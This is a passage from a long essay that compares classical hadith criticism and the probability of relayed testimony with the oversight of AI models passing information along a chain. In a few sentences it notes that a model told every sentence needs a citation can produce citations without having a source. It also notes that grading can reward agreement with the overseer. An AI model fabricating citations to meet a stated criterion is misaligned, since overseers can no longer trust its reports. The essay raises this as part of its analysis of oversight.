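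Some defects were extra words that the better versions lacked. Others were errors of attribution, since narrators often turned a saying of a Companion or a Successor into a saying of the Prophet. If most respected transmitters ascribed the words to a Companion, critics treated even a strong isnad back to the Prophet as an error. Al-Daraqutni of Baghdad (d. 995), whose book on hidden defects fills eleven printed volumes, found such an error in Muslim's collection, in a report about how God will let believers see him on the Day of Judgment. He compared the versions and concluded that the words came from Ibn Abi Layla, a Successor who died around 701.

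A model makes the same error when it credits a government report with a sentence from a blog post about the report. Correcting the error requires having the other versions. Al-Suyuti, an Egyptian scholar who died in 1505, admitted that critics of his time no longer had the notebooks and dictation records that al-Daraqutni had used. An overseer who stores only the final answer has the same problem, and storing what each model received and produced would bring them closer to al-Daraqutni's position.

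### Sound, good, weak and forged

Hadith scholars graded whole reports as well as narrators. For most of the ninth century they called a hadith either sound or weak, and "weak" covered everything from reports with minor flaws to probable forgeries. Al-Tirmidhi then introduced a grade for hadiths that fell short of sound but were strong enough to use in law. The definition of "sound" below comes from later analysts, chiefly Ibn al-Salah and Ibn Hajar, because the early critics rarely explained their terms.

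| Grade | Arabic term | What it meant | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | *sahih* | An unbroken chain of reliable narrators, with no hidden defect and no conflict with a more reliable source | Proof in law |
| Good | *hasan* | No suspected liar in the chain, no anomaly, and more than one chain | Proof in law |
| Weak | *da'if* | Below these standards, but not a forgery | Preaching and good conduct; for some jurists, law when they had nothing better |
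| Forged | *mawdu'* | Someone's invention, or words that did not come from the Prophet | None |

The grade scholars required depended on what was at stake. Ibn Hanbal (d. 855), founder of one of the Sunni schools of law, said he was strict about isnads when a hadith would permit or forbid something, and lax when it only praised a good deed. An overseer might likewise accept a weakly supported claim about the history of a pump design but demand much better support before shutting the pump down.

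Additional chains could raise a hadith's grade from weak to good, and scholars after about 1000 often upgraded hadiths this way. At least seven early critics had dismissed versions of the saying "I am the city of knowledge and Ali is its gate" as baseless. Later critics, including Ibn Hajar and al-Suyuti, considered the versions together and graded the hadith good. Later scholars had versions that earlier ones had never seen, but Brown notes that they often found their supporting chains in books where early critics had listed them as examples of a narrator's bad work. Several poor versions add little support if they all come from the same fabrication.

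Tadghout, in *The Construction of the False in Islamic Transmission Traditions*, argues that scholars produced labels such as "sound" and "fabricated" through their own practices rather than simply recording fixed facts about the texts. The history of this saying supports his argument about its grade, but changing the grade does not affect whether the Prophet spoke the words.

### Reports too widespread for collusion

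Rationalist theologians and jurists developed another scale, based on how certain a report could make its hearers. They called a report *mutawatir*, or mass-transmitted, if so many people had passed it on at every stage that they could not have colluded in a lie. Someone who has never been to China can be certain that it exists because so many people have described it. Mass-transmitted reports gave certainty, while all others gave only strong probability, which scholars considered enough for law. Scholars proposed minimums for the number of transmitters ranging from four, the number of witnesses Islamic law requires to prove adultery, to seventy, the number of men thought to have climbed Mount Sinai with Moses.

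Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi brought this scale into hadith criticism in the eleventh century, but it proved almost useless there. Ibn al-Salah thought that at most one hadith qualified as mass-transmitted, the one threatening hellfire for lying about the Prophet. Muslim scholars count between sixty and a hundred Companions who transmitted it. Al-Suyuti later listed 111 mass-transmitted hadiths, but he counted any hadith that ten or more Companions had transmitted. He did not require similar numbers at later stages of transmission, and some of his chains were unreliable.

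The idea has force because it requires large numbers of transmitters at every stage. A thousand people who heard a story from one man are no better informed than he was. But this requirement also made the standard impossible to meet. When some rationalists asked for only two transmitters at each stage, Ibn Hibban accused them of trying to destroy the Prophet's example altogether.

### Signs of forgery

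Scholars began to compile books of forged hadiths around the year 1000. The early books mostly listed faults in isnads, but from the twelfth century the compilers openly rejected hadiths for their content. Ibn al-Jawzi (d. 1201), who wrote one of the most famous of these books, told readers to treat any hadith that contradicted reason or the fundamental principles of Islam as a forgery. Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya (d. 1350), usually called Ibn al-Qayyim, gave the first systematic account of how to recognise a forgery by its content. Many of the arguments in these books were older.

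Anachronism leaves the least room for interpretation. Al-Bukhari listed a hadith in which the Prophet forbids people to break Muslim coins, and quoted an earlier scholar's objection that Muslims had no coins until al-Hajjaj, a later governor, minted them. Another hadith placed the signs of the Day of Judgment after the year 200 of the Muslim calendar (815–816 CE). Al-Bukhari remarked that the two hundred years had passed without any of the signs appearing. Ibn Maja still included this hadith in his collection, one of the six main ones, and al-Hakim declared it authentic.

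Other reports were absurd. Muslim rejected one that said each of five chapters of the Quran equals a quarter of the book. Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya dismissed a saying that a statement is true if the speaker sneezes after it, since plenty of people have sneezed while lying. His appeals to experience could also reflect sectarian prejudice. In *Critique of the Transmitted and the Touchstone*, he rejects a saying that dyers and goldsmiths are the worst liars on the grounds that Shiites lie far more.

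Writers on forgery also distrusted hadiths that promised enormous rewards for small acts. Al-Bukhari rejected a hadith that promised forgiveness of all past sins to anyone who began a pilgrimage to Mecca from Jerusalem, but his stated reason was that it conflicted with better-established reports that the Prophet had fixed other starting points.

Conflict with established texts is harder to judge because it depends on how broadly the reader interprets them. According to one hadith, the Prophet told a man who had damaged a tooth in battle to replace it with a gold one. Ibn Hibban called this a forgery because the Prophet had forbidden gold to men. Al-Dhahabi and Ibn Hajar disagreed, saying the ban did not cover prosthetics.

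Al-Juzajani's argument from silence reappears as a general rule in al-Khatib's list of signs of forgery, which includes reports of an event that many more people would have mentioned if it had happened. Al-Dhahabi applied the rule to Ratan al-Hindi, who appeared in India in the early 1200s and claimed to be a Companion of the Prophet, although nobody had heard of him in the previous six centuries.

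A few forgers confessed. Ghulam Khalil was so beloved in Baghdad that the markets closed on the day he died in the late 880s, but when someone questioned him about his dubious hadiths on righteous behaviour, he said he had forged them to soften people's hearts. Such a confession is hard to rely on because the man making it admits that he lies, but it gave critics enough reason to stop using his hadiths, regardless of which ones he had invented.

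The practice was less orderly than lists of signs of forgery suggest. Brown found that al-Khatib, who set out the rules for judging content, criticised thousands of hadiths in his history of Baghdad but never openly rejected one for its content. Al-Suyuti allowed scholars to reject a hadith for its content only after every attempt to reconcile it with the Quran and the Prophet's established example had failed.

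### Whether content should decide

The Mu'tazila, a school of rationalist theologians, wanted critics to judge content first and considered it preposterous to rely on the isnad. In a story from a much later Mu'tazilite book, someone asks their leader al-Jubba'i (d. 915 or 916) about two hadiths with the same isnad. He accepts the first, which concerns marriage. In the second, Adam argues that nobody can blame him for losing Paradise because God had willed it. Al-Jubba'i rejects it, saying the Quran, the consensus of Muslims and reason all prove it false. The second hadith also contradicted his school's belief in free will.

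The hadith party, the scholars who based law and belief on transmitted reports, feared this. They valued the isnad because it seemed to let them establish what the Prophet had said without relying on anyone's opinion of what he should have said. Ibn Qutayba (d. 889) wrote that they did not reject an authentically transmitted report for clashing with their conjectures or seeming unreasonable. The Mu'tazila cited a hadith in which the Prophet tells Muslims to compare reports with the Quran and discard any that differ, but hadith scholars rejected that hadith too.

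Ignaz Goldziher, a Hungarian scholar whose study appeared in 1889 and 1890, accepted the hadith party's own account of its methods. He concluded that Muslim critics did not notice even the crudest anachronism if the isnad was correct, and most Western scholars followed him. According to *Hadith Criticism between Traditionists and Jurisprudents*, twentieth-century Muslim reformers cited the lack of content criticism as a sign that traditional scholars were irrational.

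Brown argues that the early critics did judge content but presented their objections as faults in the chain of transmission (isnad). He collected fifteen cases from the ninth and tenth centuries in which a critic explicitly objected to what a hadith said, and in all but two the critic also criticised the chain. He thinks the hadith party could not admit that a forgery might have a perfect chain, because that would have conceded the argument to the Mu'tazila. In his view, they had to treat bad content as a sign of a bad chain, so a critic who disbelieved a report looked for a narrator to blame.

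One of his examples is a hadith in which God creates the earth on a Saturday. Al-Bukhari wrote that the words came from Ka'b al-Ahbar, an early convert from Judaism, and not from the Prophet. Critics from the fourteenth century onwards objected openly that in the Quran God creates the earth in six days, and Saturday is the seventh. Al-Bukhari may have had the same thought, but his entry mentions only the source. Muslim included the hadith in his collection.

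Brown also compared later books of forgeries with early books about narrators. Of 100 hadiths he sampled from the oldest surviving book of forgeries, by al-Maqdisi (d. 1113), 95 had already appeared in the early books. In a sample from the next oldest book, 45% had. For the first volume of Ibn al-Jawzi's work, Brown counted only hadiths whose isnads ran directly through early books on weak narrators, and these made up 44%. The figure for Ibn al-Qayyim's book, which relied on content alone, was 62%. Brown infers that the early critics had often listed these hadiths because they objected to the content.

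The fifteen cases are enough to refute Goldziher. The percentages are weaker evidence that critics routinely judged content. Al-Maqdisi also compiled a digest of one of the early books, so his 95% may reflect little more than where he found his material. The figure for Ibn al-Qayyim is stronger evidence, but Brown gives no matching figure for hadiths that later critics accepted, so it is hard to say how much overlap to expect. Brown also acknowledges assuming that critics several centuries apart found roughly the same things unacceptable.

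If Brown is right even in part, narrators' grades are less independent of content than they appear. When a student asked Ibn Ma'in why he considered Abbas ibn al-Fadl unreliable, he answered that Abbas transmitted a hadith predicting what would happen in a certain year. Anyone who later used that verdict to reject Abbas's other hadiths was unknowingly relying on Ibn Ma'in's disbelief in one prophecy. The same thing can happen when an overseer lowers a model's grade for each implausible claim without checking whether the claim was wrong. The grade then partly measures how often the model agrees with the overseer, and it will be least useful when the model is right about something surprising.

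## What historians have found about how well the hadith method worked

Hadith scholars graded chains for centuries, so their collections are in effect the results of a long trial of the method. According to tradition, al-Bukhari chose about 7,400 reports from 600,000, counting each chain separately. This shows that he was strict, but not that he rejected the right reports. Historians cannot check his choices directly, because there is no recording of what Muhammad said. They instead look for signs of copying and invention, mostly by comparing versions of the same report in books of different dates.

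### Chains that grew backwards

Goldziher had a low opinion of Muslim content criticism, an opinion Brown disputes. He also thought that many hadiths reflect the quarrels of later generations, who credited their own positions to the Prophet. Hadiths often contradict each other, which he could cite as evidence. Muslim scholars explained many contradictions by saying that a later ruling had replaced an earlier one, but this cannot explain why two reports describe the same event differently.

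The legal historian Joseph Schacht developed a way of dating reports. In *Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950), he argued that isnads tended to grow backwards. A legal opinion might first circulate as the view of a Successor, then acquire a chain to a Companion, and finally one to the Prophet. He thought legal hadiths provided evidence only as far back as about 718, nearly ninety years after Muhammad's death.

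One of his examples is a report in Malik's law book, the *Muwatta*, that al-Shafi'i also transmitted a generation later. From the latest name back to the earliest, the two chains are:

- Malik's version: Malik, al-Zuhri, Sa'id ibn al-Musayyab, the Prophet.
- Al-Shafi'i's version: "a reliable man", Layth ibn Sa'd, al-Zuhri, Sa'id ibn al-Musayyab, Abu Hurayra, the Prophet.

Sa'id was a Successor, so Malik's chain lacks a link, which al-Shafi'i's chain fills with a Companion, Abu Hurayra. Schacht concluded that between Malik's time and al-Shafi'i's, somebody had inserted Abu Hurayra's name, taking it from a parallel version with a noticeably different text.

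Other readings are possible. Al-Shafi'i's chain runs through Layth, a contemporary of Malik, and al-Zuhri may have named Abu Hurayra to one student and not to the other. Al-Shafi'i also believed that Sa'id left out only Abu Hurayra, so someone may have filled the gap with an honest guess. But a guessed name in an isnad looks the same as a remembered one, so a critic who had only the longer chain would have had no reason to suspect the Companion's name.

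In his book-length reply, *On Schacht's Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence*, the hadith scholar Muhammad Mustafa Azami re-examined Schacht's examples and accused him of unwarranted assumptions, factual errors, ignorance of geography and a misunderstanding of how early scholars quoted. The last charge matters most here because scholars often left links out of informal legal discussions, so a writer who gave a short chain in an early book may have known a longer one.

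Some of Schacht's other examples are harder to explain this way. Al-Shafi'i doubted one hadith because he could not remember hearing it with a reliable isnad, yet al-Bukhari and Muslim later recorded it with a first-class one. He called another chain "interrupted" because Malik's teacher had cited only "several scholars", and later collectors gave that chain in full. In both cases al-Shafi'i wanted a full chain and did not have one, so he was not abbreviating, although someone he never met may have had one.

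Classical scholars caught some of these improvements. Schacht mentions a report from Malik that circulated with a full chain through Abu Hurayra. Al-Tahawi, a jurist who died in 933, remarked that Malik's most reliable students transmitted it without a Companion in the chain. He had compared the students' versions, as critics did when they looked for hidden defects. The disagreement is therefore about how many the classical scholars missed. Schacht thought they had missed so many that their criticism of isnads was "irrelevant for the purpose of historical analysis".

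### Why the best chains may be the latest

The historian Joshua Little's Oxford thesis, *The Hadith of ʿĀʾišah's Marital Age*, reviews this debate and defends Schacht's rule that "the more perfect the isnād, the later the tradition" by looking at incentives. Mid-eighth-century legal works and collections rely mostly on the opinions of Successors. Reports from Companions become prominent around 800, and reports from the Prophet dominate in the ninth century. By then, al-Shafi'i's doctrine that a hadith from the Prophet overrides every other argument had spread. Schacht's *A Revaluation* calls this doctrine a startling innovation. Someone arguing a case in 850 therefore had a strong incentive to turn a Successor's opinion into a saying of the Prophet, but none to do the reverse. If both versions survive, the one attributed to the Successor is probably older.

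The same reasoning applies to broken and unbroken chains. Once critics rejected broken chains, nobody gained by inventing one, so a broken chain in a late book probably survives from an earlier time. This is a problem for any grading system that announces its criteria. Forgers could learn from the critics' standards what a good chain looked like, just as a model given the rule that every sentence needs a citation can produce citations whether or not it has a source.

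The demand for isnads also came late. Schacht judged Ibn Sirin's remark about civil strife spurious because he took it to refer to the killing of a caliph in 744, fifteen years after Ibn Sirin's death. According to Little, most historians now connect the first isnads with an earlier civil war, in the 680s, but date their regular use to after 718. By then the Companions and the older Successors were dead. A collector could still ask an informant where a story had come from, but the informant had often learned it when nobody kept track of sources. Little infers that many of the earliest names in isnads are guesses, ideals or inventions.

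### What the early books leave out

Schacht also dated hadiths by their absence from legal arguments. If a jurist argued a point without citing a hadith that would have settled it in his favour, Schacht inferred that the hadith did not yet exist. Jurists of the time sometimes reasoned the same way. Al-Shaybani, an Iraqi jurist who died around 805, said his opponents in Medina had no hadith for their doctrine, "or they would have produced it."

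Little reviews several answers from defenders of the sources. Zafar Ishaq Ansari pointed out that a jurist might have forgotten a hadith, distrusted it, or cited it in a work that is now lost. Harald Motzki, a German historian who did much to revive confidence in early chains, added that a scholar in one city might not know the hadiths of another. Patricia Crone, a leading sceptic, had already granted this and warned that polemicists also ignore evidence they dislike. Ahmed El Shamsy argues that the hadiths existed all along, but that jurists did not treat them as decisive until al-Shafi'i persuaded them to.

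Little replies to El Shamsy that the Prophet's example already carried authority in the early eighth century, so he finds it hard to believe that jurists knew thousands of reports about it and left them out of their arguments. He gives weight to a jurist's silence about a hadith only when it would have helped the jurist and supposedly came from his own city, and he treats a single omission as weak evidence. These limits remove most of the objections, but a historian must still judge what a jurist twelve centuries ago would have found helpful.

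### The common link

A shared link is a transmitter or source on which several apparently separate chains depend. When historians overlay all the isnads of a hadith, they often find that the chains converge on one man, usually from the eighth century, and that a single line of names connects him to the Prophet. They call him the common link. Schacht gave the example of a report that al-Shafi'i had by three routes:

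- Prophet → Jabir → an unnamed man of the Banu Salama → Amr → Abd al-Aziz → al-Shafi'i
- Prophet → Jabir → al-Muttalib → Amr → Ibrahim → al-Shafi'i
- Prophet → Jabir → al-Muttalib → Amr → Sulayman → an unnamed person → al-Shafi'i

The common link is Amr ibn Abi Amr, a freedman of al-Muttalib. *The common link theory in hadith*, a thesis comparing Western and Muslim views, points out that Muslim critics had noticed common links as early as the second Islamic century. Al-Tirmidhi called reports that had one "the traditions of" that man. For a classical critic, such a report rested on one man's word, and whether to accept it depended on his grade, as with Malik's report about the Prophet's helmet.

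Schacht drew the more radical conclusion that the common link, or someone using his name, had put the report into circulation and made up the earlier part of the chain to give it authority. He thought the later branches were real, because the common link's students did take the report from him and pass it on.

Schacht's example does not support this very well. He argued that Amr would hardly have hesitated between his own patron, al-Muttalib, and an unnamed man if he had really heard the report from one of them. But Ibn Hibban's advice to check a man's other students before blaming him applies to modern historians too. Two of Amr's three students name al-Muttalib, so the hesitation may have been Abd al-Aziz's rather than Amr's.

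The Dutch historian Gautier Juynboll developed the idea into a system. In his view, as Little quotes him, a saying that the common link attributes to the Prophet is really the common link's own, or at least he was the first "to put it into so many words." The pattern of names makes this plausible. If Jabir and his hearers had repeated the saying widely, some other lines of transmission should have survived. Instead, there is one name per generation for about a century, and then there are many students.

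Motzki explained the same pattern differently. He thought common links were the first people to collect reports systematically and teach them to classes. A collector names one informant for each report, so a single line of transmission leads back from him. Many lines lead forward because he teaches the report to many students. On this view, the point where the lines multiply shows when organised teaching began, and the story may be much older.

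The two sides agree more than they appear to. Little finds general agreement that the common link produced the wording that the surviving versions share. It is uncertain what the common link worked from. He may have reworded an existing report, shaped rumours into one, or invented a respectable origin for his own opinion, and he may have named his source correctly, misremembered it or lied. Motzki himself accepted that nobody can prove a common link heard the report from the man he names. In the pump example, the second model, which merges the documents, would be the common link of every report the factory writes from its text. Agreement among those reports would show only what the merged text contained, not whether it matched the log.

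### How copying creates parallel chains

In *Early Muslim Dogma* (1981), the historian Michael Cook raised the more basic problem that a common link may never have transmitted the report. Suppose Ahmad invents a saying and claims to have heard it from a famous teacher. Bakr hears it from Ahmad, but cites the teacher directly because a shorter chain is more impressive. Dawud gets it from Bakr and does the same. The teacher now seems to have taught the saying to three students, although he never said it.

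Both later men have used a form of tadlis. Schacht called the result the spread of isnads and suggested that people created additional transmitters because opponents objected to hadiths that had only one chain. If he is right, the demand for corroboration helped produce false corroboration.

Copying also undermines narrators' grades, which depended on agreement with fellow students. A student who copied all 200 of his reports from classmates would pass that test perfectly, while an honest student who remembered 15 reports the others had forgotten would look slightly worse. Critics knew about the danger and sometimes caught people, as Affan did when his notes showed that Hisham Abu al-Miqdam had dropped a name. But their evidence came almost entirely from the reports they were grading. Schacht believed that widespread fabrication in the generation before Malik had produced some of the most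 admired isnads. If so, a narrator could earn a high grade by agreeing with forgeries.

### Comparing wording and chains together

Copyists can change a chain more easily than they can hide where a text came from. In the 1990s Motzki, Gregor Schoeler and Andreas Görke developed a method that uses this, called isnad-cum-matn analysis because it studies the chain together with the text. It has five steps:

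1. Gather every surviving version of the report, with its isnad.
2. Overlay the isnads and mark each person on whom several of them converge. Besides the common link, these usually include some of his students who had several students of their own.
3. Compare the texts detail by detail and sort them into families by wording.
4. Test whether the text families match the chain families. Versions that claim to come through the same student should resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.
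5. If they match, treat what the families share as an approximation of the common link's version, and date the report to his lifetime at the latest.

The method works because people paraphrased. If a student said "wed" where his teacher had said "married", his own students would tend to repeat "wed", and the word would mark everything that came through him. Motzki argued that real transmission would produce this match between wording and chain, and that systematic forgery probably would not. If a text has one student's peculiar wording but a chain that omits him, someone has probably borrowed the text and given it a new chain. Historians need both the text and the chain to detect this, because the chain alone would look like independent support and the text alone would not show its supposed route.

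Christopher Melchert, who supervised Little's thesis, noticed that the method needs transmitters careless enough to create variants yet careful enough to preserve them. Little answers that transmitters paraphrased freely in the eighth century and became much more exact around 800, when written notes were spreading. He calls this a "pyrrhic victory" for anyone hoping to reach the Prophet's time, because transmission before the common links must have been even looser.

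An overseer can look for borrowed wording in AI-written reports too. If two reports cite separate sources but share an odd phrase or the same wrong figure, they probably have a common origin. But that origin may be the model that wrote both, since a model can produce the same phrase twice without copying.

Motzki's article "The Prophet and the Cat" (1998) shows how much depends on the fourth step. In the story, a Companion, Abu Qatada, is about to wash for prayer when a cat appears. He lets it drink from the water, and when someone is surprised, he replies that the Prophet said cats are not impure. Motzki traced versions of the story to Abu Qatada's son Abdallah (died around 714), Ikrima (died around 724) and Ishaq ibn Abdallah (died around 750). He concluded that all three went back to Abu Qatada himself, who died about forty years after the Prophet.

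Little reanalysed the texts and found that the chain to Abdallah fails the test. Motzki had accepted two versions as coming from Abdallah. One shares its phrases about tilting the vessel and washing with Ishaq's versions, and the other shares the Prophet's words with Ishaq's versions. Each is closer to Ishaq's versions than to the other, which suggests borrowing. Motzki had asked how two forgers could have chosen the same name by chance. Little replies that Ishaq's chain names Abdallah's wife as the source, so Abdallah was an obvious substitute.

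Little also finds it suspicious that supposedly separate witnesses tell the story in the same order. This is weaker evidence, since people who saw the same event would naturally do so. It is harder to explain why most of them use the same verb for tilting the vessel. Ikrima's version describes only Abu Qatada's habit and does not mention the Prophet, and Little thinks Ishaq's version may be an elaboration of it. If so, a Companion's way of treating cats became a ruling by the Prophet, much as Schacht would have predicted.

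### The report on Aisha's age

Little applied a stricter form of Motzki's method to a famous report that Aisha was six or seven when she married the Prophet and nine at the consummation. The report matters for law as well as biography, and al-Bukhari included it in his collection. In 2015 Brown had predicted that Motzki's method would date the report to about Aisha's own time.

In *A Summary of my PhD Research on the Aisha Hadith*, Little (2023) describes collecting more than 200 versions of the hadith and colouring each element of the text and each transmitter's region on one large diagram. The text families matched the chain families for a number of common links, but the earliest five died between about 761 and 779, whereas Aisha died around 678. The versions attributed to earlier figures, including al-Zuhri, Aisha's nephew Urwa and Aisha herself, did not form families. They contradicted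 each other or looked like borrowings from the later men.

Little then went beyond the method and asked which version could have given rise to the others. He chose the one from Urwa's son Hisham, who sometimes left his brother out of a chain. Hisham's vague "six or seven" could have become "six" in one place and "seven" in another. Nearly all the early transmission took place in Iraq, where Hisham moved late in life, and the early law books and biographies from Medina do not contain the report. Little concludes that Hisham created the report in Iraq between 754 and 765, probably to defend Aisha against Shiite hostility by stressing her special status.

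Brown's prediction failed, according to Little's analysis, but some parts of Little's conclusion are better supported than others. The comparison of texts and chains supports his claim that the report can be traced back no further than the mid-eighth century. His claim that Hisham invented it depends on the arguments from geography, silence and motive. Four of Hisham's students seem to have heard the report from him in Medina, and Little has to explain each of these cases away. He does so partly by citing classical critics, who said that one of the four became unreliable after moving to Iraq. A historian who rejects those critics' grades could not use this explanation. Little had also suspected for years that the report was inauthentic, though he changed his mind about who had created it and where.

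Traditionalists start from the same chains. ICRAA, a website that presents their case, counts more than a dozen of Aisha's students who transmitted her statement "with no significant wording change", and treats their agreement as corroboration. One of them is Urwa, whose version it traces through at least four of his own students. Little, by contrast, treats close agreement between separate early chains as a sign of copying, because people at that time rarely repeated anything word for word.

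Each inference holds if its premise is true. Honest parallel chains should produce matching texts if transmitters repeat exact words, but matching texts need another explanation if transmitters paraphrase. Most of the historical evidence suggests that transmitters paraphrased in the first century of Islam, as Ibn al-Salah himself accepted. But a sentence containing two ages can be paraphrased in few ways, so its wording is weaker evidence about copying than the wording of a long story would be.

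### Dates that do not depend on the chains

A few hadiths can be dated independently of their chains. Some prophecies match events up to a certain point and then go wrong, which suggests that someone composed them at that point. Cook used such prophecies to test whether common links gave the right dates. Little describes one whose chains converge on Qatada (c. 680–735), although its content seems to come from the generation before him. Görke concluded that Qatada was slightly too young to have invented the prophecy but had given it its surviving form. This fits Motzki's view of the common link as a collector better than Juynboll's view of the common link as an originator. However, this is only one case, and prophecies may not be typical of hadiths.

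Historians can also use early non-Muslim writings, and reports that later Muslims had little reason to invent because they clash with later Muslim beliefs. Little notes that both kinds of evidence are rare. Isnad-cum-matn analysis can't be applied to most hadiths because it needs many versions of a report. So nobody has been able to estimate what share of the hadiths that critics graded sound are authentic, or how many authentic ones they rejected.

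Little recommends presuming that any hadith is unreliable until evidence shows otherwise. Defenders of the classical method accept the hadith critics' grades unless there is reason to overturn them. Neither side has a measured error rate to justify where it puts the burden of proof.

Even a perfect analysis of this kind would date the report but could not show whether it is true. If Hisham invented a saying and his students repeated it faithfully, the text families and chain families would still match. If he was the only person left who remembered something true, the chains would also converge on him, and the report would look like his invention.

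## What probability theory says about relayed and corroborated claims

Probability theory shows how the error rates of several transmitters combine, and when agreement between chains is weaker evidence than it seems. The basic rules are more than three hundred years old. The error rates themselves have to be measured, and historians have no measured rate for hadith narrators.

### Hooper's two rules

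George Hooper's *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* appeared anonymously in the Royal Society's journal in 1699. Hooper rated a reporter by integrity and by ability. Ability meant understanding a report and remembering it until passing it on. Hadith critics had looked for much the same qualities, but Hooper put numbers on them. If a man hears that he has come into £1,200 and would pay up to £200 to insure against the news being false, the news is worth £1,000 to him, so the reporter has given him five sixths of full certainty.

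If that reporter heard the news from someone equally credible, the man is left with five sixths of five sixths, or 25/36. Every further relay multiplies the figure by five sixths. If each relay has reliability p, r relays leave p^r. Four relays, as in the pump example, leave (5/6)^4, or about 0.48. Hooper compared this to the present value of money due in the future. At 6% interest, a sum due in twelve years is worth about half as much today, and a report that keeps 100/106 of its credibility at each relay keeps about half of it after twelve relays.

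For several people who separately report the same thing, Hooper multiplied their chances of failure. If each reporter gives 5/6 of full certainty, the first leaves 1/6 missing. The second supplies 5/6 of that missing sixth, which leaves 1/36 missing and gives a combined reliability of 35/36. A third raises it to 215/216. For three reporters with reliabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the combined reliability is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃), and each further reporter adds another factor to the product.

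Hooper also pointed out that a story as a whole is less reliable than each of its details. Suppose a reporter is five sixths reliable for a story with six details, and any failure affects one detail. A given detail is then wrong one time in 36. After four relays by equally reliable reporters, the reliability is 0.89 for a single detail and 0.48 for the whole story. An overseer who reads that a model is 83% accurate therefore needs to know whether the figure refers to whole summaries or to single claims.

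### Laplace's correction

Hooper's product is the chance that every relay worked, and a report can still be true when one of them failed. His rule therefore doesn't support his claim that a report down to half of full certainty is equally likely to be true or false. The statistician Glenn Shafer gives the example of Betty, whom he considers 90% reliable and who tells him that a tree limb has fallen on his car. If she is reliable, the limb fell, but it may have fallen even if she isn't. Her statement supports the claim to degree 0.9 and gives him no reason to disbelieve it. *The combination of evidence* (Shafer, 1986) treats Hooper's rule for concurrent reporters as the simplest case of combining evidence in this way.

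To find the chance that the claim is true, an overseer has to know how often a failed chain is right by luck. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked this out for one example in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his treatise on probability. Someone draws a ticket from an urn of n numbered tickets, and a chain of witnesses passes on the number. Each witness repeats what he heard with probability p, and otherwise names one of the other tickets at random.

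Let y be the chance that the number is right at some point in the chain. The next witness can give the right number in two ways:

- The number he heard is right and he repeats it, with probability p × y.
- The number he heard is wrong, he changes it, and he happens to pick the right one from the n − 1 others, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − y)/(n − 1).

Adding these gives the new value of y. A little algebra shows that each relay multiplies the distance between y and 1/n by (np − 1)/(n − 1). Since the number is certainly right before anyone passes it on, the chance that it is right after r relays is:

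1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × ((np − 1)/(n − 1))^r

With a reliability of five sixths at each relay, the formula gives these results:

| Possible values | 1 relay | 4 relays | 12 relays | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Unlimited | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0 |

The bottom row of the table shows Hooper's rule. After a long chain of relays, the chance that the listener has the correct value is the same as it was before anyone spoke. That chance is zero only if the number of possible values is unlimited. A yes-or-no claim is more likely to be correct than Hooper's rule implies, because a second error reverses the first, but after twelve relays it is no better than a coin toss.

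Laplace warned that real mistakes are not spread evenly over the wrong tickets, because people more easily confuse tickets that look alike. Models also make some mistakes more often than others. If the models in a chain tend to replace unusual figures with typical ones, the reported figure moves towards the typical one as the chain gets longer, and the overseer ends up reading what the models would have guessed without the log.

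### Multiplication and the weakest-link rule

Hadith critics rated a chain of transmitters by its weakest link instead of multiplying the reliabilities. Under their rule, a chain of twenty transmitters with a reliability of 0.99 each counts as 0.99, while multiplication gives 0.99^20, or about 0.82. The two rules can also rank chains in opposite orders. A single transmitter at 0.9 ranks below the twenty-transmitter chain under the weakest-link rule but above it under multiplication. Raja, who proposes the weakest-link rule for AI systems, concedes that a plain minimum ignores the damage from a second pass through the same lossy step.

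Multiplication is correct if the relays fail independently, so that success at one does not change the probability of success at the next. It gives too low a figure if they all fail on the same claims. Suppose every relay uses a model that garbles the same 1% of claims because it cannot handle a particular kind of table. Any claim that survives the first relay then survives all twenty, and the chain is 0.99 reliable. A chain can be no more reliable than its weakest link, so 0.99 is the best case. In the worst case, each relay garbles a different 1% of the claims, which leaves 0.80 after twenty relays. An overseer who knows the error rates but not how the errors overlap therefore knows only that the chain's reliability is between 0.80 and 0.99.

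When different tools and models handle the text, multiplying the reliabilities of the relays is usually the safer assumption, and it is close to the worst case here. When one model makes several of the relays, as may happen in the pump example, the chain's reliability is probably higher than that product. How much accuracy models lose at each relay has to be measured by experiment.

The weakest-link rule is more defensible when grades are not numbers, because grades such as "sincere" and "reliable" can be ranked but not multiplied. The rule also works well for rejecting a chain that contains a known liar, but it is a poor way to compare a long chain with a short one.

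The philosopher John Pollock defended a weakest-link principle for arguments in *Degrees of justification*, but he also denied that two arguments for a conclusion can justify it more than either does alone. An overseer who accepted both principles would have to stop counting corroboration as extra support, and so reject the hadith scholars' practice of upgrading a weak report that had several chains of transmission. Pollock did not think degrees of justification behave like probabilities, so his theory is of little use for estimating how often a figure is relayed unchanged.

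### Chains that share a source

Hooper's rule for concurrent reporters applies only if they are independent. He calculated that ten chains of twelve relays, where each chain alone has a credibility of one half, would together make a report more than a thousand times as likely to be true as false. If all ten chains begin with the same eyewitness, and every reporter, including the eyewitness, has a reliability of 100/106, the odds fall to about 16 to 1.

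Treating chains that share a source as independent overstates their combined reliability. For example, if a source has a reliability of 0.9 and two chains each relay its claim with a reliability of 0.8, each chain has an overall reliability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Assuming independence gives a combined reliability of 1 − 0.28² = 0.92. But the source has to be right, and at least one chain has to relay its claim correctly, so the combined reliability is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.864.

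| Chains | Treated as independent | With the shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.978 | 0.893 |
| 10 | 0.999997 | 0.900 |

Further chains can only add certainty that the source made the claim, so the probability that the claim is true never rises above 0.9. The error from treating the chains as independent looks modest with two chains, but with ten an overseer would expect three errors in a million claims when the true rate is one in ten. The dispute over the common link is based on this arithmetic.

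### Why an unlikely detail counts for more

Hooper's rule gives the same result whatever the witnesses agree on. If two witnesses are each right 60% of the time, the probability that their shared claim is true is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, whether they agree that a ticket was odd-numbered or that it was number 73. Laplace used Bayes' rule, which compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false.

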